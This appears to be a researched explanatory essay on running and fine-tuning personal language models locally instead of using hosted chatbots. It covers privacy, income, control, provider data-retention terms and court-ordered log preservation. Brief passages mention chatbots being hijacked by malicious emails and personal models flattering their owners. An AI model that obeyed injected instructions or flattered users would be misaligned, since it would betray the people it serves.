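# Local, personally trained language models as an alternative to centralised AI services: the case and its weak points

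## What a local, personally trained language model is

A local, personally trained language model is a text-generating AI program that runs on its user's own computer and has been trained further on that user's writing, messages or files. Most people instead use language models over the internet, through services such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that run in a company's data centre. Some researchers and commentators want many more people to switch to local, personally trained models because they expect this to reduce surveillance, spam, the size of companies' collections of personal data, and dependence on a few providers. Critics answer that the models people can run at home are weaker, cost more per answer, and are harder to secure and inspect.

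"Local" and "personally trained" are separate properties, and a model can have either one without the other. Seeing why takes a little machinery.

### Tokens, weights and training

A language model works on tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that splits "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den" but keeps "beautiful" whole. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, gives an example in *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?* (2025). After "That movie was really", a model might give "amazing" a probability of 30%, "terrible" 28% and "disappointing" 3%. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

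The model calculates those percentages using a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026 for use on personal computers, has 29.6 billion of them.

Training sets the model's weights, which start out random. A training program runs the model over a very large body of text and, after each prediction, adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. This first stage is called pretraining and can take months for a large commercial model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, chosen set of text, and van Duijn and colleagues say this usually takes minutes to hours. Inference is running the finished model to get answers.

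Inference does not change a model's weights, so typing a secret into a chatbot does not by itself store the secret in the model. The secret is part of the input while the model computes an answer, and it reaches the weights only if someone later trains the model on that conversation.

A trained model is a file of numbers plus some code, so a company can keep the file and sell access, or it can publish the file. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight if its makers provide the complete weights, the tokenizer (the part that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run it on any input. In the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define "open source" more broadly to also include source code, training data and documentation, though they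 note that people still disagree about which components must be available.

Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may run and alter them. However, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* describes the training data only in general terms, as public data, data from third parties, and information from Meta's own products and services, so users cannot find out exactly what the model was trained on.

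### Getting a large model onto a small machine

Frontier models, the most capable at a given date, are far too big to run on a laptop. Developers shrink models in two main ways.

One method is distillation, in which a large "teacher" model trains a smaller "student". Ordinary text shows the student only that one reviewer wrote "terrible", whereas the teacher gives a percentage for each word that could have come next. The student can then see which wrong answers were nearly right, so it learns more from each sentence. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from a more capable model of its own, Muse Spark. Stanley, who is sympathetic to local models, concedes that distillation is a limited way to escape the big companies, because what a small model can do depends on the large model it came from, and the best large models still take resources that few organisations have.

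The other is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. At 16 bits, or two bytes, 29.6 billion weights fill about 59 gigabytes, and Meta lists 64 gigabytes of video memory (the memory on a graphics card) as the hardware for the full-precision version. Very few home computers have that much. Rounding the weights to roughly four bits shrinks the text model to a 16.8-gigabyte file, for a 24-gigabyte card. A version with more careful rounding takes 19.7 gigabytes, for a 32-gigabyte card.

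Rounding discards information, which should make the answers worse, but Meta reports an average loss of only 1.0% for the smaller file and 0.2% for the larger one across 15 common benchmarks. These are Meta's own measurements, and an average can hide a bigger drop on one test.

### One question about a medical letter

Suppose a hospital consultant sends a woman a letter full of abbreviations. She gives it to a chatbot and asks what the letter says about her kidneys.

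If the chatbot is ChatGPT, on an ordinary personal account, the letter travels like this:

1. Her browser sends the letter and the question over the internet. Encryption normally hides the text from the network operators in between, but it ends at the company's door, because the model needs readable text to work on. (Some hosts offer confidential computing, which processes data in a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read.)
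2. The company's computers run the model and send back an answer. At this point the provider can see both the question and the attached document.
3. OpenAI keeps the conversation on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere. A limited number of authorised staff and contractors may open it for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, or to improve the models. She can opt out of the last one. OpenAI also logs this access.
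4. The conversation stays in her account until she deletes it. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, deletion removes it from her view at once and schedules it for permanent erasure within 30 days. There are exceptions for chats that OpenAI has already stripped of identifying details, and for material it has to keep for security or legal reasons.

She could have used a temporary chat. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the company does not train on such a chat unless she saves it, but may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. OpenAI also does not train on content from business accounts by default.

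Probably no human ever reads her letter. OpenAI's help pages list who may read it, not how often anyone does. But the company asks users not to enter "sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used", and a letter about one's kidneys seems to contain such information.

For the local route, she downloaded the 16.8-gigabyte file some days earlier, along with llama.cpp, a free program that can run it. The program opens a chat page in her browser that looks like a website but has her own computer's address. The letter goes from her disk into memory, the graphics card does the arithmetic, and the answer appears on the screen. Meta receives nothing, and the program would work just as well with the network cable unplugged.

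That prevents the provider from reading the letter, but anyone who can get into the computer still can, such as a relative who knows the password or a repair technician. Malware can read it too. If the chat program keeps a history and the disk backs itself up to an online service, a copy of the letter goes to that service. If she connects the model to a web-search tool, words from the letter can end up in a search query.

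Users can also easily be wrong about whether a model is running on their own machine. Meta's instructions for Muse Glimmer and *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts the model's files for download, both explain how to connect the model to an assistant program called OpenClaw. Meta's instructions set the address to the user's own machine, while Hugging Face's guide sets it to a rented server in a data centre. With the second setting, the user's text goes to that server, even though the assistant and model are the same.

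### Three ways to make a model personal

*A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) defines a personalised model as one that aims to produce the most probable response *y* given both a query *q* and the user's personal data *C* (it maximises P(*y* | *q*, *C*)), whereas an ordinary model uses only *q*. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists three ways to supply *C*: putting it in the prompt, retrieving it from an external store, and fine-tuning.

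**Saved notes.** The software keeps a short text about the user ("has kidney disease, prefers short answers") and adds it to the input along with the question. This is roughly what hosted chatbots call memory. At first ChatGPT wrote such notes only during a conversation, usually on a strong cue such as "remember that". In April 2025 OpenAI added a process it calls "dreaming", which compiles notes from past chats in the background. Depending on plan and region, memory can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

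OpenAI stores the notes on its systems and keeps saved memories separate from the chats they came from, so deleting the conversation about the letter does not necessarily delete a note that she has kidney disease. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users to remove the note, the original chat and any other source that contains the fact. With a local model, the notes can be a text file on her own disk. In both cases the notes are a summary and leave out some detail.

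**Retrieval.** Here she keeps the documents themselves, say ten years of hospital letters, with a searchable index. For each question, the software finds the most relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. This preserves detail that a summary would drop, though Liu and colleagues note that the search can also return irrelevant material. If she keeps the archive at home but uses a hosted model, the provider still receives the passages most relevant to each question.

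Notes and retrieval do not change the model's weights, so without the notes and the archive it is the same model everyone else has.

**Fine-tuning** does change the numbers the model computes with. A training program adjusts weights using her letters, emails or past conversations. Usually it leaves the original weights alone and trains an adapter, a small set of added weights that the software applies on top of them. LoRA is the most common method. The result is a file of numbers, not a list of facts she could read or delete one by one. If she regrets including one letter, the straightforward remedy is to train again without it.

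Liu and colleagues distinguish between a single adapter for all users and a separate adapter for each user. A single adapter often requires people to hand their data to a central provider. Separate adapters are better for privacy, but users' own hardware may not be powerful enough to train them.

Fine-tuning, adapters and retrieval can be combined, and the public-policy scholar Michael Ahn uses "personal AI" to mean a mixture of the three (*How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, 2026). But only fine-tuning produces a personal model in the strict sense, meaning one whose weights have been further trained on one person's data and are under that person's control. A chatbot that only stores facts about its user, such as a birthday, has not been trained in this way.

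### What "personally trained" can mean in practice

Almost nobody trains a language model from scratch, though Van Duijn and colleagues have their students build a small chatbot that way as an exercise. Ahn expects AI to move onto personal devices much as computing moved from mainframes to PCs, but he says individuals will not train the underlying models on their laptops. He expects central training to continue and adaptation to happen locally.

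Two obstacles prevent people from pretraining a leading model on their own writing alone. Pretraining one costs millions of dollars, and no one has written enough, even counting a lifetime of email. SmolLM3, one of Hugging Face's compact models for small devices, was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens. The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition, limits entrants to between 10 and 100 million, to match the amount of language a child takes in during early development. Even the upper figure is less than a hundred-thousandth of SmolLM3's training data.

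"Personally trained" means fine-tuning an open-weight model that a company or institute has already built, and even that can require more than a home computer. According to Hugging Face, training an adapter for Muse Glimmer at 16-bit precision in practice requires at least one data-centre graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. Retraining all the weights takes eight such cards. The compressed model runs on a 24-gigabyte card, so a person might reasonably use a model at home and rent a machine to train it.

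Where a model runs, who controls its weights, and whose data it was trained on can vary independently. Someone controls the weights if they have a copy that they can keep, alter or move, and that no provider can change or withdraw.

| Set-up | Where it runs | Who controls the weights | Whose data shaped the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained local model | User's computer | User | The maker's training data |
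| Hosted chatbot with memory | Company's data centre | Company | The company's training data, perhaps including users' chats; the user's notes affect only the input |
| Personal model on rented machines | Someone else's data centre | User | The maker's training data, then the user's |
| Personal model at home | User's computer | User | The maker's training data, then the user's |

The hosted chatbot's user controls neither the machine nor the weights, though the chatbot may well *feel* like the most personal of the four because it has details of the kidneys, the birthday and the trip in July. The personal model on rented machines is hard to classify. Its owner can move the weights to another host whenever she likes, but while she uses the model, the letter is readable on the host's hardware unless the host offers confidential computing. "The maker's training data" appears in every row. A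 personal model built on Muse Glimmer would still get most of its abilities from Meta's training, including whatever data Meta took from its own products.

The table also shows that the reasons for running a model locally differ from the reasons for training it. If the woman's only worry is who reads her letter, the local model in the first row is enough without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning doesn't make the letter any more private, and if she rents a machine to do it, she has to send her letters to someone else's computer.

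## The written arguments for personal models and the first objections

Privacy alone can justify running a model at home, but the writers who want people to *train* their own models are mostly concerned about jobs and who will hold power once machines do most of the work.

### What the advocates want

In *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel makes three complaints about hosted services. When a company replaces a worker with an AI, the worker's pay in effect goes to the AI provider. Data centres draw enormous amounts of electricity at single points on the grid, which he suspects is why xAI runs methane generators at its Colossus site. Customers also have little say over hosted models, because providers retire versions that people rely on and mostly hide the models' reasoning.

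Raffel thinks local open-weight models would let users see more of what the software does and change it, and that spreading out the demand for power might make it easier to meet from clean sources. In *but what about video games?*, Glyph (2026) grants that spreading out the demand would help people who live next to data centres, but expects total consumption to rise because large facilities use less energy for the same work.

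Raffel admits that none of this obviously protects anyone's job. A company that can cheaply hand the work to an AI has no reason to keep an employee just because she has a local model. So he also wants "user-specific models". A "Colin model" would write in Raffel's voice and reflect his tastes, and anyone who wanted to use it would have to work with him.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who later founded Workshop Labs to build such models, reach a similar conclusion through economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society* (2025), they start from Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners fail because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people. In their example, you know that your neighbours keep saying they want a coffee shop, and a very clever corporation doesn't. They call this tacit knowledge and think it will keep people economically relevant, since most of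 it isn't in the text that AI companies train on.

Their website *The Intelligence Curse* turns this into a programme. The "curse" is that states and companies that no longer need people's work lose their incentive to invest in people. Drago and Laine want fine-tuning to be easy enough for individuals and small businesses to put their own judgement into a model. They want people to hold their own data and keep it away from central AI systems. They also want "alignment to the user", meaning AI agents that act on one person's values instead of a company's rules or an average of humanity's values. Each agent would earn money for one person, and the state would tax that person's income.

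Drago and Laine don't expect this to work forever. They hope to keep humans useful for "at least a few years" so that politics can catch up. Part of their evidence was a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. By that trend, AIs in 2025 were almost seven years away from doing month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. Drago and Laine thought algorithmic breakthroughs would very likely shorten that wait, but they expected AIs to take longer to master vague tasks that depend on local context than well-defined software tasks.

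In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern Branwen (2026) proposes a model that imitates its owner outright. Gwern would start from a model that lacks a standard assistant personality and fine-tune it on the owner's emails, chat logs and notes. Fine-tuning continues during use, so a correction changes the weights and the model doesn't repeat the mistake the next day. The owner gets a question whenever the model can't confidently predict what they would want. If this works, the questions become less frequent, until the owner gets only a few hard ones a day.

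Gwern also hopes for better security. An ordinary chatbot takes instructions from anyone, so it can be hijacked by a malicious email. He speculates that a model that "knows who it is" would treat the email as its owner would, as text from a stranger, and could screen the owner's other messages too, but he has not shown this. His planned prototype is a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about a gigabyte of his own writing. The test is whether he can type one sentence and get an essay he would publish unchanged. Very few people have written a gigabyte of text, so success would show only that the method works for Gwern, though he expects later versions to need much less.

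Stanley asks a more modest question: what would have to happen for local models to catch on? He names four developments that would help:

- progress at the frontier stalls;
- small models keep getting more efficient;
- specialised models turn out to be more useful than giant general ones;
- people and companies start to insist on privacy.

Small models have kept improving, but so have frontier models, so that may not be enough. Sean Goedecke, in *No, local models will not win*, thinks a model running on a laptop might match one of today's flagship models within a year, but that users will by then find that level too weak because they choose the strongest model they can afford. Raffel instead expects that local models will soon be "good enough" to help with most work, even if they stay some months behind the frontier.

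Writers on personal models disagree about whether people's demands will keep rising, and the answer probably depends on the task. Cyrus Lopez (2025), in *Local AI Needs to be the Norm*, concedes that local models aren't as smart and replies "so what?" His news app summarises an article already on the reader's phone, so the model needs little other information. A programmer who wants to delegate a whole day's work probably needs a more capable model.

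### The argument in six premises

Put together, the case for personal models looks something like this:

1. A few companies can read what their users type, hold the records of millions of people, decide which models exist and on what terms, and collect money that used to go to workers. Cheap AI text also makes spam and scams worse.
2. If a model runs on the user's own machine, her text need not go to anyone.
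3. If she has her own copy of the weights, no company can change or withdraw the model she relies on.
4. If she trains the model on her own data, it learns things about her work, tastes and contacts that no general model knows.
5. The models that ordinary people can afford to run are good enough for most purposes, or soon will be.
6. Enough people will take the trouble for the benefits to reach society as a whole.

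None of these writers defends all six arguments. Gwern thinks running a model at home is usually a mistake, and Stanley doubts that most people will bother. The harms also need different remedies, so a person could accept the argument about privacy and reject the one about income.

| Harm | Property that should prevent it | First doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | Where the model runs | Confidential computing aims to give similar protection on a company's hardware |
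| Pooled personal data | Where the model runs, and where its notes and files are | Email providers, employers and hospitals still have their own copies |
| Spam and scams | Whose data shaped the model | A filter may not need personal training, and scammers can have personal models too |
| Central control | Who controls the weights | A few rich companies still decide which open-weight models to release |
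| Lost income | Whose data shaped the model, together with who controls it | Employers may get the same data, or not need it |

The link between personal models and spam is the weakest. Closing every hosted service would not stop a spammer with a local model. In the Hacker News discussion of *Guardian Angels*, one reader asked whether a model that imitates a successful scammer would simply help him scam, and another answered "Definitely!" Drago and Laine recommend that language models scan incoming messages, but they don't say that each recipient has to train her own. Personal training might help the filter learn what is normal for her, for instance that her daughter never asks for gift cards, but a line in a notes file could provide the same information.

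On control, Raffel worries about the supply of open-weight models. They are expensive to develop, and the best ones come from rich companies, many of them Chinese, that may stop giving them away as costs rise. Users can keep the weights they already have, but they can't make anyone release the next version. Raffel proposes public funding as a solution.

### Would your own model protect your income?

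Raffel's income argument depends on scarcity. Colin's model does something other models can't, and only Colin can provide it, so people have to pay him.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much he could charge. Suppose an employer can rent a general model for a yearly cost *c* and gets work worth *G* out of it. Colin and his model together produce work worth *P*, and he asks for a wage *w*. The employer does better with Colin only if *P* − *w* is greater than *G* − *c*, so the most Colin can ask for is

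*w* = *c* + (*P* − *G*).

Drago and Laine worry about a system that could replace a skilled worker for around $20,000 a year. If Colin's work is worth $5,000 more than that system's, his wage can't exceed $25,000, and he has to pay for running his own model out of it. If the price of the general system drops to $2,000, the most he can earn drops to $7,000. In the end he lives on *P* − *G*, the extra value he and his data add, and he keeps it only while nobody else can obtain it.

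If a general model does the job, *P* − *G* is small and owning a personal model hardly matters. Raffel suspects that many companies would accept worse work from an AI if it were fast and cheap. This is one of his reasons for wanting personal models, but it also counts against them, because an employer who accepts worse work is unlikely to pay extra for Colin's particular style. Gwern expects companies to keep people while they need them in the process, and to see "no reason to keep them" afterwards. People are slow, so a programmer who has to check the output of ten AI agents can't compete with ten thousand agents that nobody checks. He wants personal models to make people perhaps a hundred times more productive so that they can keep up for a while.

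Drago and Laine would answer that tacit knowledge keeps *P* − *G* large. But tacit knowledge protects a worker largely because it is hard to get out of her head, and the purpose of a personal model is to put it in a file. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Once It Has Been Trained, Who Will Own My Digital Twin?* (2024) raises the worry that a valuable employee may never really leave a company that can extract and store what she knows.

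One objection is that an employer could demand a worker's personal model. Some employers already get such a model without asking. *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026) reports that staff at a gaming media company in Shandong, China, found themselves exchanging messages with an AI model trained on the working habits and conversations of a colleague who had resigned. *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (Caixin Global, 2026) says companies now want workers to turn their experience and intuition into prompts and workflows that remain after they leave.

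The Shandong case is a problem for the income argument because the employer could get a model of the employee from a record of his working life, even if he didn't own one himself. A worker can keep her own model on her laptop, but most of the emails and documents that could be used to train another model to do her job are on the company's systems.

The law doesn't clearly help her. Andrew Bratt, of the law firm Gowling WLG, writes that employers generally own what employees produce at work, but that it is an open question whether this covers a model of the employee's judgement and style. In the UK, according to Mondaq's *AI digital twins in the workplace*, refusing to help build such a model is unlikely to be a fundamental breach of contract unless the contract clearly requires it. Employers can write the requirement into new contracts, and most applicants will sign. According to The Scholarly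 Kitchen, probably nobody would turn down a job at the University of Illinois because of its intellectual property policy.

Some people argue for the opposite rule. In *Who Owns My AI Twin?*, Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues (2024) want the law to recognise individuals as the owners of their AI twins because the twins consist of their personal data. In HRD's *Digital twins are coming. Is HR ready?*, Skellett, who heads a company, says that employers only rent their workers, so they could rent the digital versions too. His company pays for results instead of hours, which makes that easier to arrange. If courts or contracts adopted his view, the income argument would be much stronger, but its strength would come mostly from the law or the contract.

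A personal model is a file, and a stolen copy works exactly as well as the original. Raffel says his plan needs some way to prevent theft, but he doesn't offer one. If Colin sells answers from his model, a customer could also imitate it without stealing the file, by saving a few thousand answers and training a new model on them, much as companies distil small models from large ones. Either kind of copy would be harder to remedy than a stolen password, because Colin can't easily change the taste his model has learned.

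The argument seems strongest for people who work for themselves, such as a consultant who owns her records and whose clients want her opinion in particular. These people already have some bargaining power. An employee gets little from the plan if a general model can nearly do her work and her employer has ten years of her email. Drago and Laine concede that tools like these may widen the gap between the most talented people and everyone else, and they expect this to make redistribution more important.

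### Which of your wishes should it follow?

Gwern, Drago and Laine all want a model that serves one person's values. In LessWrong's discussion of *Guardian Angels*, a commenter points out that a person's own values conflict. A model serving a woman addicted to online sports betting would have to choose whether to help her find better odds or help her stop. Someone in a failing marriage may want help staying at one time and help leaving at another.

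Gwern's general answer is that the model should ask. But the model would get the answer she gives today, and the commenter is asking whether to trust that answer. Another commenter there, who had tried fine-tuning models to match his own behaviour, said the results were always extremely biased and that he couldn't separate serving his wishes from flattering him.

Hosted services also have a version of this problem. Alex Komoroske, who runs a software company, argues in the Cosmos Institute's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future* that a company that depends on keeping users engaged will gradually make its assistant tell them what they want to hear. A personal model removes the company's motive to flatter, but its owner will still like being flattered.

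### Power stations, personal computers and email

The broadest objection to local models is that decentralised systems have often given way to centralised ones. *The case against local LLMs*, by Vivek Haldar, who runs local models himself and would love to see them spread, gives several examples. Factories once generated their own electricity but soon switched to the grid. Water supply and rubbish collection also became centralised. The web began as a system that anyone could take part in as an equal, but a few large providers now dominate it.

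Advocates compare personal models to personal computers. Drago and Laine point out that computers could have stayed tools for large companies and bureaucracies, but the personal computer put them in everyone's hands. Ahn makes the same comparison. Stanley compares models to energy sources instead. Small models will be like solar cells if they come close enough to the big ones, but if useful models keep needing data centres, they will be like nuclear reactors.

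It is probably better to ask why electricity centralised, and whether the same reasons apply to language models, than to trade more examples. One of those reasons does apply. A data centre can answer many people's questions at once for little more than the cost of answering one, while a home machine serves only its owner and sits idle most of the day. Drago and Laine acknowledge this, though they hope every home will eventually have a graphics card.

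But privacy matters far more with language models than with electricity. One unit of electricity is the same as another, and the power company learns little from supplying it, whereas a model provider learns a great deal from a question about a kidney letter. The grid comparison therefore gives good reason to expect hosted models to be cheaper, but hardly any reason to think they will satisfy people who care about privacy.

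Haldar's better objection is that owning something means looking after it. Somebody has to install the updates and fix what breaks, he says, but people who want to decentralise things talk about control. The best-known form of this objection comes from Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messaging app Signal: "People don't want to run their own servers, and never will." Both Stanley and Gwern quote it.

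In *My first impressions of web3*, Marlinspike (2022) examined blockchain projects, which promised to replace big internet platforms with networks that nobody owned. He built some small applications and found that almost all such applications reached the blockchain through one of two companies. He also made a digital collectible, which disappeared from his digital wallet when one large marketplace removed it from its listings. The record was still on the blockchain, but the wallet got its information from the marketplace. So a system can be decentralised by design while nearly all its users depend on the same few firms.

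Stanley applies the lesson to email. Anyone may run a mail server, but most people use Gmail or one of a couple of other big services. The comparison is a little unfair to local models. Marlinspike complains that running his own mail server gains him no privacy, because Gmail is at the other end of his messages anyway. A person who asks a local model about a letter shares it with nobody, so she gets the full privacy benefit even if none of her friends use local models.

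Several people replied to Marlinspike that "never" was too strong. André Staltz pointed out that some people do want their own servers. Olivier Forget, in *Unpacking Moxie's "People don't want to run their own servers"*, agreed that home servers are very hard for non-technical people but thought the change had already begun in some ways. A commenter on the Spritely Institute's forum gave the most useful reply, which was that people will gladly *run* servers but don't want to *administer* them.

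Lopez's news app lets readers run a local model without administering it. It uses a language model that Apple builds into its devices, so the reader doesn't have to choose or install one, and the article never leaves the phone. But Apple chose and maintains the model, so the reader gets the privacy of a local model with no more control over the weights than she would have with a hosted one.

She would have to do much more under Raffel's plan. He lists some of the questions a beginner faces: which models fit the machine, which compressed version to choose, which program runs it best, and how long the model should "think". She would also have to gather her training data, and presumably train again whenever she moved to a better base model. Better software could hide most of this. But if nearly everybody relied on one company's software to do that, the company would be in much the same position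 as Marlinspike's marketplace.

### Does the model have to be at home?

Some of the strongest supporters of personal AI don't want the model at home. Gwern calls local models "particularly dangerous a temptation" and thinks people who love them tend to look for justifications afterwards. Houses have limited electricity and unreliable internet connections, and relatives and burglars can get at the machine. He also rejects ordinary cloud services, because US law gives people much weaker privacy rights over data they have handed to a company. He would put each personal AI on its own tamper-proof server in a data centre, with end-to-end encryption between it and its owner. He expects a startup to sell this, at first for more than $1,000 a month.

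Marlinspike reached a similar view through a different argument, writing in 2022 that if people won't run servers, engineers should use cryptography to "distribute trust without having to distribute infrastructure". He has since started a hosted chatbot called Confer. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot*, it encrypts conversations with a key that stays on the user's device. Gizmodo's *Signal's Founder Turns His Attention to AI's Privacy Problem* adds that the model runs under confidential computing and that the hardware produces an attestation, a cryptographic proof that lets the user's device check that the server is running the right software.

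Drago and Laine would accept confidential computing of this kind for now, while graphics cards are expensive. Komoroske proposes shared models rather than personal ones, with each person's context kept private and portable. He thinks that central models may be inevitable and that the danger is letting the company that runs them also hold people's memories and files.

| Proposal | Where the model runs | Who controls the weights | Trained on one person's data? |
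|---|---|---|---|
| Raffel | User's computer | User | Yes, mainly to protect income |
| Drago and Laine | Ideally the user's computer; a data centre with confidential computing for now | User | Yes |
| Gwern | A dedicated, tamper-proof server | Meant to be the user, though a company runs the server | Yes, continually |
| Lopez | User's phone | Apple | No |
| Marlinspike (Confer) | A protected area of a company's server | The service | No |
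| Komoroske | Shared infrastructure | Provider | No; personal context stays separate |

Everyone in the table who wants to train a model on one person's data also wants that person to control it, which makes sense because it is dangerous to let a company control a detailed imitation of someone. They disagree about where to keep the model because they trust different things to protect it. Gwern and Marlinspike rely on special hardware to stop the server's operator from accessing it, while Raffel relies on ordinary people to secure their own computers.

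## What documents and incidents show about hosted services

Advocates of personal models mostly base their case on what hosted services could do to people. In *Online inference with LLMs is a security and privacy risk*, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik makes the usual argument that companies say they won't train on your data, but outsiders can hardly check this, and the terms can change later. He recommends running models locally.

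Companies' terms, court files and news reports show which of these harms have actually happened. Even for those, a local model isn't always the best remedy. Sometimes a setting or a contract would have worked just as well, and sometimes running the model at home creates new work for its owner.

### What the terms allow

The rules for personal accounts at three large providers come from OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), and two pages by Anthropic, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) and *How long do you store my data?*

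| Service | Does it train on chats? | How long does it keep them? | What happens after deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them | Erased within 30 days, except chats already stripped of identifying details and material kept for security or legal reasons |
| Gemini | Yes, unless the user turns off "Keep Activity" | 18 months by default; 72 hours with the setting off | Chats that human reviewers have read stay for up to three years |
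| Claude | Yes, if the user's setting allows it | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | Erased from storage within 30 days and not used in future training |

If the woman with the kidney letter gives it to Gemini and a human reviewer reads it, Google will keep the reviewed copy for up to three years, disconnected from her account, even if she deletes the chat. Turning off "Keep Activity" stops Google from using her future chats to improve its models, unless she sends feedback. Google still uses human reviewers to protect its services and the public, even when the setting is off.

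The broadest comparison is *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which covers 28 policies, help pages and notices from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. It concludes that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default and to keep some chats indefinitely. The evidence about Amazon is thinner, because its privacy policy didn't mention AI training and the researchers had to rely on a notice in the chatbot's window. Only Microsoft described removing details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training on them.

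Policies show what a company allows itself to do. They are weaker evidence of what it does, since lawyers often write "may" to leave room. They also go out of date quickly. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy*, a page that tracks the document with machine-written summaries, lists five important changes between the start of May and September 2026. Olejnik is therefore right that terms change, though not every change is for the worse, since one of the five gave people who aren't logged in more ways to opt out.

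King and colleagues describe a two-tiered system in which companies normally exclude business customers' chats from training, while ordinary users have to find the setting that excludes theirs. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company normally deletes within 30 days what business customers send through its API (the connection that lets other software use Claude). Some organisations have negotiated "zero data retention", under which the provider doesn't store their inputs and outputs.

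Even a zero-retention contract may not cover a provider's best models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* describes a rule that took effect on 9 June 2026 for the company's most capable models. Organisations that had been using Claude without retention must now turn it on in any workspace where they want to use one of these models, though they can leave their other workspaces unchanged. A hospital that insists on zero retention must therefore accept a weaker model in exchange for privacy, much like a person who runs a model on a laptop.

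### Who reads the chats

OpenAI had long said on its help pages that authorised contractors may open some conversations. In September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the chatbot's replies. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal details first, but it admits that sensitive details can get through.

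*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) explains that reviewers can also see a summary of the user's saved memories above the conversation. The summary sometimes reveals what else the person has used ChatGPT for and roughly where she lives. So if the woman with the kidney letter later asks about hotels, a reviewer of the hotel chat could conceivably learn about her kidneys.

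Removing a username doesn't make a conversation anonymous. King and colleagues describe a case in which contractors for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifying information in chats. The reporters identified at least one person.

Invented but reasonable numbers give a rough idea of how likely it is that someone reads her chats. If 500 contractors each read 100 conversations a day, five days a week, they read 250,000 a week. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so in a given week a reviewer would read something by about one user in 3,600, or roughly one in 70 over a year. The kidney letter itself would almost certainly go unread, but the contractors would still read 13 million conversations a year.

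Two ChatGPT users have since sued OpenAI, claiming it misled them about how private their conversations were, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI's best defence is presumably that it had published the practice. But when Cox asked where it tells users, it didn't answer until after he had published, then pointed to a help page. In Europe the location of the notice may matter. Constantin cites a September 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court that when a company collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient can't identify them.

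A local model would have kept the contractors from reading any chats. But for most people, opting out of model improvement is free and removes the main reason anyone would read their chats. Anthropic told reporters that its own reviewers see chats only from users who have turned model improvement on.

The reviewers' work is also useful because part of their job, Cox writes, is to make ChatGPT less inclined to flatter people and agree with them. Someone who runs a model at home contributes no conversations to this work but still wants a model that somebody has corrected.

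### The order to keep deleted chats

The best evidence that a deletion promise can fail comes from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023 for training on its articles, and other news organisations brought similar claims. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to see whether it had reproduced their work, and complained that OpenAI was deleting some of those logs.

In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything and asked instead whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. She still had no clear answer by 13 May, when she ordered the company to keep all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

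The order covered people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and developers who used the API without a zero-retention agreement, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not cover enterprise or education customers. It also excluded zero-retention customers, because OpenAI had no record of their chats to preserve.

OpenAI fought the order, and its duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI would keep the data it already held, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and would continue saving the outputs of certain agreed accounts. OpenAI said in October 2025 that the older chats were stored securely and that only a small legal and security team could access them. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs,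 US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the parties were still waiting on 2 November 2026 for a summary judgment ruling. An American who deleted a chat in June 2025 therefore can't safely assume that it is gone.

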